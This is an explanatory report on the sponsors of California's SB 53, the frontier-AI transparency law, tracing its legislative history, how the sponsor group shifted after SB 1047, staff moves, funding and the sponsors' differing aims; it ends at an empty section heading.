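# The sponsors of California's SB 53 and how they bargained with each other

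## Bill sponsors in California and the passage of SB 53

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is a California law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, known as "frontier" models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in January 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law requires large AI companies to publish how they guard against catastrophes and starts work on CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Three advocacy organisations with different priorities sponsored the bill. Encode is a youth-led group that campaigns for AI safety, the Secure AI Project works on severe harm from advanced AI, and Economic Security California Action focuses mainly on who holds wealth and economic power. Much of the bargaining over the bill,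 both among the sponsors and with others, took place in private.

### What a sponsor does

In the United States Congress, a bill's sponsor is a legislator. In California, the legislator whose name is on the bill is its author, and the sponsor is the person or group who brought the idea or the wording to that legislator, according to the lobbyist Chris Micheli's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* (2024). Under the slightly wider definition in the California Senate's *Glossary Of Terms*, a legislator can also be a sponsor, but the sponsor still develops a measure and then pushes for its passage.

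Bill-tracking sites tend to follow the congressional usage of "sponsor", so LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists two Democratic legislators as the bill's sponsors and none of the three organisations. Journalists also mix the two usages. The San Francisco Public Press, a local newsroom, correctly calls Encode a co-sponsor of SB 53, but the same article describes Wiener as "sponsoring" his earlier AI bill. The official staff analysis is a better place to check. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), prepared for the Senate's last vote, lists the three organisations under the heading "source".

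A sponsored bill usually starts outside the Capitol. The League of California Cities' *Navigating the Legislative Process* (2020) describes a group with an idea looking for a legislator who will agree to author it. The Legislative Counsel, the legislature's own legal office, then drafts the formal text, even when the sponsor has supplied complete wording. After that, the sponsor campaigns for the bill by lobbying, writing to committees, recruiting other organisations to do the same, and supplying witnesses. In public broadcaster KQED's 2015 investigation, *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself*, a former lobbyist described the sponsor's job as drafting, writing talking points and lobbying, as "a partner along the way".

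Sponsors get very little time at a hearing. Lobbyists and sponsors may not present a bill to a committee, as Micheli noted in April 2026; the bill's author does that. By custom, according to Capitol Weekly, two witnesses on each side then testify, and everyone else may only state a name, an affiliation and a position. SB 53's last hearing, on 11 September 2025, followed this format. A transcript from the news outlet CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), shows Wiener presenting the bill. Adam Billen of Encode and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action followed with two minutes each, while Doug Subers, representing the Secure AI Project, spoke one sentence.

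Sponsors also expect to hear about proposed amendments and to argue over them, but formally the author decides whether to accept them. According to Micheli, the author's staff still deal with opponents, committees and the press. Practice varies a good deal. The legislative director of an anti-tax group, the Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association, told KQED that sponsorship meant taking ownership of a bill. State Senator Jerry Hill used the word only for bills that lobbyists controlled throughout, including the choice of amendments, so he did not consider a tax bill sponsored even though airlines had reportedly drafted language for it. The label on SB 53 therefore shows that the three groups were partners in the bill, but not how much of the text they wrote.

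Outside groups often sponsor bills in California. In *Groups as Lawmakers*, the political scientist Mary Kroeger (2022) examined bill analyses from 1993 to 2014 and found outside sponsors on 40% of all bills and on over 60% of those that became law. Sponsored bills were still more likely to pass after she matched bills on a number of other traits, though groups may also simply back the bills with the best prospects. KQED found a much lower share for the 2013–14 session, 716 of 4,800 bills, or 15%. Part of that gap may be due to legislators not disclosing their sponsors. Neither house requires disclosure, and committee staff take sponsors' names from a form that the bill author's office fills in voluntarily. Capitol insiders told KQED that legislators had become reluctant to name sponsors after critical newspaper coverage in 2010. Wiener disclosed his, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's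 April analysis, *SB 53* (2025), already listed all three.

### From the veto to the signature

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier AI. In 2024 he carried SB 1047, which had a partly different set of sponsors. That bill would have required developers of frontier models to adopt safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Both houses passed it, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, Newsom shared the aim of preventing catastrophes but thought the bill restricted frontier AI regardless of its use and was poorly suited to the pace of the technology.

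Along with the veto, Newsom set up the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court. According to Senator Wiener's office, Newsom asked the group for workable guardrails based on empirical, scientific evidence. This gave Wiener a way to try again, because a bill that followed the governor's own experts would be harder for him to veto. Wiener told the Assembly's privacy committee in July 2025 that, "given the veto", he had to be sure the administration was on board.

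However, he introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025 without waiting for the experts. The version that the Senate passed 37–0 on 28 May contained only CalCompute and protections for whistleblowers at AI companies. It met almost no resistance, and the California Chamber of Commerce, which later opposed the bill, took no position on it.

The Working Group published its final report in June. It endorsed no particular bill, but it called for more transparency about safety practices, stronger whistleblower protection, and a system for reporting adverse events that would combine mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. Wiener had signalled earlier in the year that he would draw on the report. On 8 July he amended SB 53 to require published safety protocols and reports of serious incidents. He announced the expansion the next day, and Encode AI (2025), as Encode also calls itself,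 applauded it in a press release that named all three organisations as co-sponsors. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report's emphasis on transparency may have been the green light Wiener needed.

The new text had its first hearing on 16 July, when Wiener accepted a package of committee amendments (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). One of them would have required developers to undergo yearly outside audits from 2030 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*). Jacqui Irwin, an assembly member who had not voted for SB 1047, complained that the committee had had about a week to digest the material, and pressed Wiener to settle with the opposition before the floor vote. The Chamber of Commerce now opposed the bill unless he amended it further.

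Legislators narrowed SB 53 in two steps. On 29 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which vets bills for their cost to the state, passed it with amendments that entered the text on 2 September. On 5 September Wiener accepted a second set on the Assembly floor, which was substantial enough to send the bill back to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In *SB 53* (2025), the committee's staff counted thirteen changes since July, including the removal of the audits and a 90% cut in the maximum fine, and wrote that the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. The committee heard the bill on 11 September, the Assembly passed it on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes on 13 September.

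The votes below come from the legislature's roll calls and action history as LegiScan reproduces them.

| Date in 2025 | Body | Ayes–noes | Text under vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 13–0 | Whistleblowers and CalCompute |
| 8 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 13–0 | Same |
| 23 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 6–0 | Same |
| 28 May | Senate floor | 37–0 | Same |
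| 1 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 12–0 | Same |
| 16 July | Assembly privacy committee | 10–0 | With transparency, incident reports and audits |
| 29 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–1 | First narrowing |
| 11 September | Assembly privacy committee | 12–1 | Second narrowing |
| 12 September | Assembly floor | 59–7 | Final |
| 13 September | Senate floor, on the Assembly's changes | 29–8 | Final |

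The 37–0 vote does not show how much the Senate supported AI safety rules, because the bill did not yet include any duty to publish safety plans or report incidents. Senators voted on those duties only once, in September, and eight of them voted no.

The official Assembly vote on SB 53 was 59–7, but counts of 45–7 and 57–7 also circulate. The 45–7 count comes from an Office of Senate Floor Analyses document finished at 10:23 on the evening of the vote, with a note that the roll call was not yet available. California legislators can often add their votes after the first count. At the July hearing, the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, announced seven votes for SB 53 and held the roll open for absent members, and the final tally was ten. Something similar probably happened on the floor, since all three counts have seven noes and only the ayes differ. The origin of the 57–7 count is less clear, but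 it may have been taken later, while the roll was still open.

### What the enacted law requires

The text did not change after 5 September, so the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of that version describes the law. It covers frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in one incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The incident must take one of three forms: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack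 or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model when releasing it, and large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models that they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to that office, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who work on the risk of such incidents from retaliation when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. A state consortium must produce a plan for CalCompute by 1 January 2027 if the legislature funds the work.

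### What the public can learn about the bargaining

CalMatters (2025) analysed the year's hearings and found that most Californian bills get little public debate, often after secret negotiations with lobbyists. SB 53 is better documented than most. Every version of its text is public, as are the roll calls, committee analyses and transcripts, and organisations' letters are also available.

These documents lag behind the bill. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reprinted a letter from the Secure AI Project and its allies describing a version in which developers reported incidents to the Attorney General, who could also change the definition of a large developer. By the date of the analysis, the bill sent those reports to the Office of Emergency Services and no longer let the Attorney General change the definition. The letter is good evidence of how the sponsors defended the summer bill, but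 not of what they thought of the final one. Committee staff warned on 11 September that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

Several participants have confirmed that they negotiated over the bill. Billen told the committee that the last amendments came out of talks with the governor's administration and other stakeholders, and Wiener said much the same. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025), Wiener thanked the administration for helping to refine the bill. His staff acknowledged to the San Francisco Public Press that he had held discussions with TechNet, a technology trade group, and that the AI company Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Sunny Gandhi of Encode told the same newsroom that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team over the whistleblower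 clauses, and that Encode took their worries about trade secrets seriously.

The newsroom then requested legislative records to find out who had asked for what, but received only an archive of letters to committees. The Senate Rules Committee released no communications with Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption that allows but does not require the legislature to withhold them. Wiener said that he could not recall the details of the end-of-session amendments, and his office declined to name the people and organisations involved. Lobbying disclosures would not show who requested the changes either, since, as KQED explained in 2015, they list the bills a lobbyist worked on each quarter but do not describe the work.

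The dealings among the three sponsors are even harder to trace. They appear as co-sponsors in the July and September hearings and in the Senate floor analysis, with no account of any terms between them. Successive drafts show which provisions survived, and the sponsors later explained some of their reasons. But the drafts don't show whether a clause removed on 5 September was dropped because the governor's office insisted, because a company objected, or because one sponsor was willing to give it up to protect something else.

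## Why the sponsor group changed after SB 1047

Two of SB 53's three sponsors had already worked together on SB 1047. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists the 2024 sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Encode Justice later shortened its name to Encode. Economic Security California Action returned with the same director, Teri Olle. The Action Fund did not return, and by April 2025 the newly founded Secure AI Project had replaced it as the third sponsor.

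None of the people involved appears to have explained the change in public. *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), a podcast episode from the legal publication Lawfare, covers the defeat of SB 1047 and the making of SB 53 at some length but does not mention the change of sponsors. Any account of the reasons is therefore an inference. The Action Fund may have become a political liability, or it may have turned to federal or other work. Its staff may have left and taken their expertise with them. Wiener may also have wanted a sponsor better suited to a narrower bill. More than one of these could be true, but the evidence is far better for the staff moves than for the rest.

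### What the Action Fund did on SB 1047

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, was founded by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who directs it. The Action Fund is its lobbying arm. Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel in 2024, said on a podcast that May that the Center had set it up partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept making inquiries. He said a charity could not do that kind of direct policy work. Federal tax law does let charities do a limited amount of lobbying. Calvin later told Pirate Wires (2024), a technology publication critical of the bill, that the fund dated from after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor". Pirate Wires concluded that Wiener contacted the Center, the Center created the Action Fund, and Wiener then asked the fund to co-sponsor the bill.

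In each of these versions, Wiener went to the sponsor, whereas usually an outside group looks for an author. He had published an outline of the bill in 2023, and Calvin said Wiener asked all three future sponsors to help fill in the details.

Accounts differ on how much of the text came from the Action Fund. Pirate Wires claimed that the fund wrote the bill "in all but name". Goldman's Fortune article *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (2024) credited Hendrycks personally with a big role in the drafting. Calvin described the fund's part as technical advice and said that Wiener and his staff "made the final call" on what went in. Calvin had an interest in saying so, but his account fits Wiener's formal control over the text as the bill's author.

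The fund's staff also worked on the bill after its introduction. In *Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, a Georgetown Security Studies Review podcast episode, Thomas Woodside, then a policy analyst at the Action Fund, and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice discussed lobbying legislators and amending the bill in response to feedback. Wiener made large changes that year to the provisions on open-source models and shutting models down. It is unclear which of these changes the Action Fund proposed, accepted or resisted.

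The sponsors also sought endorsements. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, endorsed SB 1047, as did Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models. Hendrycks had advised xAI on safety since 2023. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which told the supporters' side using anonymous sources, gave Hendrycks much of the credit for Musk's support but described this as a guess. Other endorsements clearly came through other sponsors. Encode Justice, for instance, recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

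The Center and its lobbying arm also argued for the bill in public. Shortly after Wiener introduced it, Hendrycks published a long thread explaining and defending its provisions. He linked to a page, paid for by the Action Fund, that urged people to contact their legislators. He testified before a Judiciary Committee on 2 July 2024. When the Assembly passed the bill in late August, Wiener's office issued a press release quoting Calvin for the fund and Hendrycks for the Center, but only one person from each of the other sponsors.

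### The dispute over Hendrycks's equity

Hendrycks was also a co-founder of Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for making AI systems safer and more secure. It launched publicly on 16 July 2024, two weeks after his testimony. Three days later, Pirate Wires argued that he could have a significant conflict of interest, because Gray Swan's products looked well placed to help developers comply with SB 1047's safety protocols and audits. The article also raised the concern that, if the company's tools became the normal way to test a model, Hendrycks would have helped write the rules and would also control part of the testing used to check that developers followed them.

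Hendrycks replied that the bill's audits were the kind an accountancy firm does, and that they would check whether a developer had done what it said it did without judging the quality of its testing. He added that Gray Swan did not plan to offer such audits and that he had no part in any effort to do so. Pirate Wires answered that an auditor would still need data, which a tool like Shade, one of Gray Swan's first two products, could collect. It also noted that the company's website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", while he had described himself only as an advisor.

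The point about data is somewhat persuasive, since the bill would have raised demand for safety testing whoever did the auditing. But it was unclear how much Gray Swan would have gained. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so there would have been few regulated customers. Pirate Wires reported one contract, worth about £129,000, with the British government.

Gray Swan (2024) responded on 25 July, nine days after the launch. It took no position on SB 1047, said that it would never be a compliance auditing company, and described its products as useful to AI developers of any size. It announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". Astral Codex Ten valued the equity at about $20 million and said that he gave it away. Gray Swan's statement contains no figure and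 does not explain what happened to the shares, so the blog is the only source for the amount.

The affair gave Wiener a possible reason to want a different sponsor, but there is little sign that he acted on it in 2024. The August press release quoted Hendrycks about a month after the divestment. Wiener's office would probably have left him out if it had considered him an embarrassment.

By 2025 Wiener may have felt differently. He told Frazier and Rozenshtein that the fight over SB 1047 had been "exceptionally painful" and had cost him supporters. When one of the hosts reminded him that critics had accused his side of being insular and holding "cloak and dagger type sessions", he dismissed this as conspiracy thinking. He said he had texted the 2023 outline to venture capitalists and senior people in tech, and later sent a draft to several people who ended up opposing the bill. He neither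 defended the Action Fund nor distanced himself from it. He may have thought a new sponsor would spare him the same accusations, but this is only a guess.

The specific complaint had also lost most of its basis by then, because Hendrycks no longer owned any of Gray Swan and the version of SB 53 before the Senate in April 2025 had no audit provisions. A July 2025 analysis of the bill by Assembly committee staff quotes him, as director of the Center for AI Safety, on the danger of persuasive AI systems. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for the September hearing, cites his textbook and the Center's public statement on AI risk. Staff analysts do not choose a bill's sponsors, so this shows only that citing him was still acceptable in Sacramento.

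### Whether the Action Fund backed SB 53

The Action Fund does not seem to have joined the campaign for SB 53 even as an ordinary supporter. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the analysis for the April hearing, lists thirteen supporters besides the sponsors. Several of these work on AI safety, including Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but neither the Action Fund nor its parent is there. (The list does include the Center for AI Policy, which is a separate organisation with a confusingly similar name.)

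The Center for AI Safety was still missing at the end of the process. Encode AI's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025), dated 24 September, lists most of its signatories alphabetically, and the Center for AI Safety does not appear where it would fall, between the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the Center for Digital Democracy. *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), which Olle's organisation, Economic Security California Action, issued when Newsom signed the bill, describes a "multi-year campaign" led by Wiener and the three 2025 sponsors. The campaign could only be a multi-year one if it included SB 1047, yet the release credits the sponsor that joined in 2025 and omits the Center for AI Safety, which had sponsored the earlier bill. A short press statement has little room for a full history, so the omission may mean only that the current partners were sharing the credit.

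The fund's absence from both the April list and the September letter suggests that it had stepped back altogether, since an endorsement from a former lead sponsor would have been worth advertising. Support lists are incomplete, though, because an organisation can back a bill by telephone, or by a letter to one committee that never reaches another.

It is harder to say what the fund was doing instead. The Center for AI Safety followed the bill and reported its passage in its newsletter issue *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The same issue links to a paper on superintelligence strategy, a course on AI safety, and a new platform for expert commentary. It also mentions a reply by Hendrycks and a co-author to critics of "Mutually Assured AI Malfunction", the idea that rival states could deter one another from racing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's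 projects. That argument is addressed to national governments and has little to do with state legislatures.

In November 2024, Hendrycks became an adviser to Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI models. He took no equity and said the job paid $12 a year, compared with $1 at xAI. Goldman thought the appointment might strengthen Scale AI's ties to the incoming Trump administration because Hendrycks was close to Musk.

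This evidence doesn't establish that the Action Fund gave up California for Washington, because the newsletter describes the activities of the Center, and the fund is a separate body with its own work. The Center didn't abandon policy either. In an undated announcement of a new chief operating officer, the Center for AI Safety described itself as expanding its work in "research, policy, and field-building". A shift in priorities is plausible, but the departure of the people who ran the SB 1047 campaign could as easily have been its cause as its result.

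### Where the Action Fund's staff went

Calvin moved to Encode, where he became vice president of state affairs and general counsel. Encode's staff biography, *Nathan Calvin*, says that while at the Action Fund he "spearheaded collaboration with Senator Wiener and Encode on SB 1047". Woodside co-founded the Secure AI Project and became its senior policy adviser. The Intelligence Horizon's podcast *What SB 53 Actually Does and What Comes Next in AI Policy* introduces him as a lead advocate for SB 53. The Secure AI Project's other known link to the Center is its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, who was the Center's policy lead before he started the new organisation. He had started it by February 2025, shortly after Wiener introduced SB 53.

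| Person | During SB 1047 | During SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Nathan Calvin | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, senior policy counsel | Encode, vice president of state affairs and general counsel |
| Thomas Woodside | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, policy analyst | Secure AI Project, co-founder and senior policy adviser |
| Nick Beckstead | Center for AI Safety, policy lead (exact dates unclear) | Secure AI Project, co-founder and chief executive |
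| Sunny Gandhi | Encode Justice, vice president of political affairs | Encode |
| Teri Olle | Economic Security California Action, director | Economic Security California Action, director |
| Dan Hendrycks | Center for AI Safety, executive director | No known part in the campaign |

The people who had changed employers took significant roles in 2025. CalMatters' *Nathan Calvin*, a record of his testimony, shows him speaking on SB 53 as Encode's representative at the hearings of 1 and 16 July. Encode also quoted him when it announced its co-sponsorship of the expanded bill. *Nathan Calvin*, a speaker's profile from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, calls him "a central figure" behind SB 53. Encode also had continuity in its own staff. According to Tech Policy Press' *Sunny Gandhi*, Gandhi led the organisation's co-sponsorship of SB 1047, and he was still speaking for Encode about SB 53.

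This evidence suggests that the Action Fund had not become a political liability. If a connection with it had damaged the bill, the sponsors probably wouldn't have made two of its former employees leading advocates. People may still have objected to Hendrycks himself or to the Center's name, which would explain keeping the staff but dropping the organisation. The record is consistent with both explanations and doesn't show which is right.

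The staff moves show how the group kept its knowledge of the subject, but not why Calvin, Woodside and Beckstead left. They may have wanted to keep working on state legislation when the Center did not, thought a new organisation would be more effective after the veto, or had better offers. When Calvin and Woodside left, the Action Fund lost two of the people who knew Wiener's office and the legislature best, and it would have had to rebuild before it could sponsor another bill.

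### Whether a narrower bill needed a different sponsor

SB 53 was a much smaller bill than SB 1047, even after Wiener expanded it in July 2025. According to a comparison by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have created a state Board of Frontier Models with power to issue regulations, and required operators of large computing clusters to check whether customers intended to train a covered model. Penalties for harm caused by a model could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offence. Wiener called SB 1047 a liability law and said that the approach "didn't fly", whereas SB 53 was mostly about transparency.

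After the veto, Dean Ball, a policy writer outside the campaign, suggested in a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprinted that supporters break SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as whistleblower protection or transparency requirements. He was arguing against a plan, floated by Rob Wiblin of the podcast 80,000 Hours, for AI safety advocates to join unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation behind one very broad bill. Wiener's first version of SB 53 resembled Ball's proposal, since it consisted of what Wiener called the two least controversial pieces of SB 1047, but there is no evidence that he got the idea from Ball.

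A smaller bill does not explain the choice of the Secure AI Project, however. A group that defends whistleblowers, or a union, would have been a more obvious partner for the January text. The Secure AI Project was devoted to severe harm from advanced AI, as the Action Fund was, and involved some of the same people. The choice makes sense if Wiener expected the bill to grow. He told Frazier and Rozenshtein that he had planned from the start to consider additions, and the safety rules he added in July needed advocates who could explain them to legislators. It is not known whether he approached the Secure AI Project, as he had approached the sponsors of SB 1047, or whether its founders came to him.

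Most likely, the same experts stayed involved but worked through different organisations, for reasons the participants have not made public. The three sponsors of SB 53 were formally independent in 2025, but former Action Fund employees held senior posts at two of them, Encode and the Secure AI Project, and both had been through the SB 1047 campaign alongside Olle's organisation. These two safety groups probably needed little negotiation to agree on the safety provisions. Any real differences were more likely between them and Economic Security California Action, whose interest in AI had a different origin.

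## The three sponsors: aims, staff and money

SB 53's three sponsors differed in age, resources and purpose. Encode had three full-time employees, and the Secure AI Project had only just started. Economic Security California Action belonged to a national organisation whose political arm raised $4.6 million in 2024. The two safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, shared a donor, the investor Jaan Tallinn. His published grants for 2025 do not include Economic Security California Action or its parent.

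### Encode

Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice in 2020, when she was 15. Her first campaign was against Proposition 25, a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithms that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant. Voters rejected it that November. Encode therefore began with a harm from existing software, whereas SB 53 addresses catastrophes. By 2024 Encode was co-sponsoring SB 1047.

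When staff of the California Assembly analysed SB 53 in the summer of 2025, they still called the group by its older name, Encode Justice, though its registered name was Encode AI Corporation.

Encode was very small for an organisation with such a public role. It had three full-time staff, and Revanur was not one of them because she was still at college (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, its general counsel, was 29, and Sunny Gandhi ran political affairs.

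Encode AI made up for its small size by organising other people. In the first half of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which would have blocked SB 53 and most of what state campaigners wanted. Encode says it was instrumental in rallying opposition to the ban, through five open letters in a month and a half that together represented more than 150 organisations and 850 parents. That is its own assessment, but the letters show that it could recruit well beyond the small circle of people who work on catastrophic risk.

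Encode also opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure, which would give investors a larger role in a company founded as a nonprofit. It argued against the plan in court, which later caused trouble for Encode.

### The Secure AI Project

Nick Beckstead and Thomas Woodside were running the Secure AI Project by February 2025. It was new enough that Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) called it the "Safe AI Project" when listing the campaign's leaders in the first paragraph, though it used the correct name further down.

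Its total staff size is unclear. It had no record of its own on AI policy before SB 53, though its founders had experience with SB 1047. Its focus on severe harm made its purpose narrower than either partner's.

The organisation's tax status is also uncertain. A list of grants names it as Secure AI Project, Inc. under the heading "Receiving Charity", but the same column includes a limited liability company and a public benefit corporation, so the heading does not prove that it is a charity. Its status matters because charities can do only a limited amount of lobbying.

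### Economic Security California Action

The third sponsor came out of the Economic Security Project, a national organisation that promotes guaranteed income (regular cash payments without conditions) and opposes monopolies. Its political arm, Economic Security Project Action, dates from 2018. The tax returns in ProPublica's *Economic Security Project Action Inc* list Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, as chair and Natalie Foster as president. The political arm is a social welfare organisation under federal tax law, so it can lobby much more freely than a charity, but its donors get no tax deduction.

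InfluenceWatch, a conservative website about advocacy groups, describes Economic Security Project Action as a project of the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a lobbying nonprofit. However, the group has filed its own returns, with its own officers, for every year since 2018. It is now formally a separate organisation, though the fund may have helped it.

The Economic Security Project had worked in California for more than seven years when it launched a state affiliate, Economic Security California, whose aims included guardrails for AI from the start. The launch was probably in 2023 or 2024. The announcement is undated, but the national group's tax returns list Teri Olle as its California campaign director for 2022 and as director of Economic Security California for 2023.

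Olle had a long career in campaigning before she worked on AI. According to The Org's *Teri Olle*, she started as a lawyer, then worked to ban toxic chemicals and pesticides, reduce hunger and improve women's representation in politics. The staff page in Economic Security California Action's *A bold economic agenda for the Golden State* lists six people, including her. They could also draw on the national group's staff, who are spread over several states, according to Economic Security Project Action.

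Most of the California group's work had nothing to do with AI. It helped run a guaranteed income trial in Stockton, and by its count more than thirty such pilots in California have reached 10,000 people. It also pressed for larger state tax credits for low-income families. Its interest in AI came from its other main concern, corporate power. Economic Security California Action warned that earlier mistakes could be repeated with AI if a few companies were allowed to entrench themselves, and called for "inclusive public AI development".

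The group also promoted CalRx, California's programme for supplying low-cost medicines, as a model of a public option, a state-backed alternative to what private companies sell. Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025) applied the same reasoning to computing, a market it saw as dominated by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

In Sacramento, the group worked on a wide range of bills besides SB 53. CalMatters' *Economic Security Project Action*, which combines the national group with its affiliates, records testimony in 2025 on unpaid wages, employment contracts that restrain trade, and automated decision systems, as well as on SB 53 in March and September. It also records support for SB 763, a bill on penalties for conspiracies against trade. CalMatters decides which names to link, so some entries may belong to other organisations,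 but the pattern fits the group's own account of its priorities.

### Money and lobbying

The best figures for the two safety groups come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for Tallinn to make. Tallinn is a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. The fund's evaluators, called recommenders, estimate how valuable each additional dollar would be to each applicant, and Tallinn indicates how much he wants to defer to each recommender. Software then simulates different ways of dividing the money, and he can adjust the final amounts.

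The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $516,000 for Encode and $383,000 for the Secure AI Project. The fund also makes early payments, called speculation grants, before it finishes evaluating applications. The Secure AI Project had already received $520,000 this way, more than the evaluators later recommended. Encode's early payment of $234,000 counted towards the $516,000, so the two groups got roughly the same amount, assuming Tallinn paid Encode's recommendation in full. Both grants were for general support and weren't tied to SB 53.

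The same round included a recommendation of $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The fund evidently still had Tallinn's support, so losing it is a less likely explanation for the fund's absence from the SB 53 campaign.

Economic Security Project Action had much more money, but its accounts cover the whole country and do not show how much it spent in California. Its revenue rose from $2.5 million in 2023 to $4.6 million in 2024, and its spending from $1.7 million to $3.6 million. Contributions made up $4.4 million of its 2024 revenue. The summary of the return does not list the donors.

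The returns give a hint about Olle's work. In 2024 the political arm paid her $107,602 and related organisations paid her $71,734, not counting benefits. The political arm's share of her pay rose from 40% in 2023 to 60%. The increase may have more to do with the presidential election than with SB 1047, which she was promoting that year, because the share for Adam Ruben, who ran the national group's campaigns, also rose over the same period, from 40% to 55%.

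The table shows what can be put in dollars.

| Sponsor | 2024 | 2025 | Lobbying in Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | No total established | $516,000 recommended for Tallinn's funding | No figure established |
| Secure AI Project | No total established; it may not have existed yet | $520,000 received from Tallinn's funding | No figure established |
| Economic Security California Action | No separate total; its national parent's political arm raised $4.60 million and spent $3.61 million | No total established; the latest return is for 2024 | No figure established |

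The gap in the last column is the most serious one for a study of how the sponsors worked. CalMatters shows no financial transactions for Economic Security Project Action, but that part of its database covers campaign donations, gifts, independent expenditures and travel, so the group may still have spent money on lobbying. California's quarterly lobbying reports cover such spending, but its total probably wouldn't show how much went on SB 53, particularly because the group worked on so many bills.

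Even without those figures, the grants suggest that neither safety group could have paid for a large campaign. Half a million dollars covers a few salaries and some professional help. Economic Security California Action had a bigger organisation behind it, but it also had many other expenses.

### Where their aims met and where they differed

All three sponsors wanted large AI companies to answer to someone outside the company. The Secure AI Project wanted outsiders to be able to see how developers handle dangerous models. Encode wanted that too, and it also challenged OpenAI over who would control the company. Economic Security California Action objected to the companies' market power, whether or not their models were dangerous.

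The sponsors differed more over why they wanted accountability. If three companies ran all the world's advanced AI with perfect safety, the Secure AI Project would have most of what it was set up to achieve, but Economic Security California Action would still face its main problem, the concentration of wealth and power. Suppose instead that computing power were cheap and widely shared but nobody checked what people built with it. That would largely satisfy an economic-justice group but alarm a safety group. Neither sponsor's view was this simple. Economic Security California Action had campaigned for the safety rules in SB 1047 and publicised a poll in favour of the bill. But the difference in aims shows why the public computing programme mattered more to it than to the other sponsors.

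Encode falls between the other two sponsors, though closer to the Secure AI Project. It began in the fight over bail algorithms and worked with parents, which gave it more in common with Economic Security California Action than a purely technical group would have had. By 2025, however, it shared a major donor with the Secure AI Project, and a former Action Fund lawyer was leading much of its work on the bill. Evaluators in the grant round's separate "Fairness Track" recommended nothing for Encode, but this is only weak evidence of how funders saw the group, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund cautioned that evaluators often strayed outside their tracks that year.

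Encode was the sponsor best placed to talk to both sides in the bargaining, but it is not documented whether it acted as a go-between.

### OpenAI's subpoena

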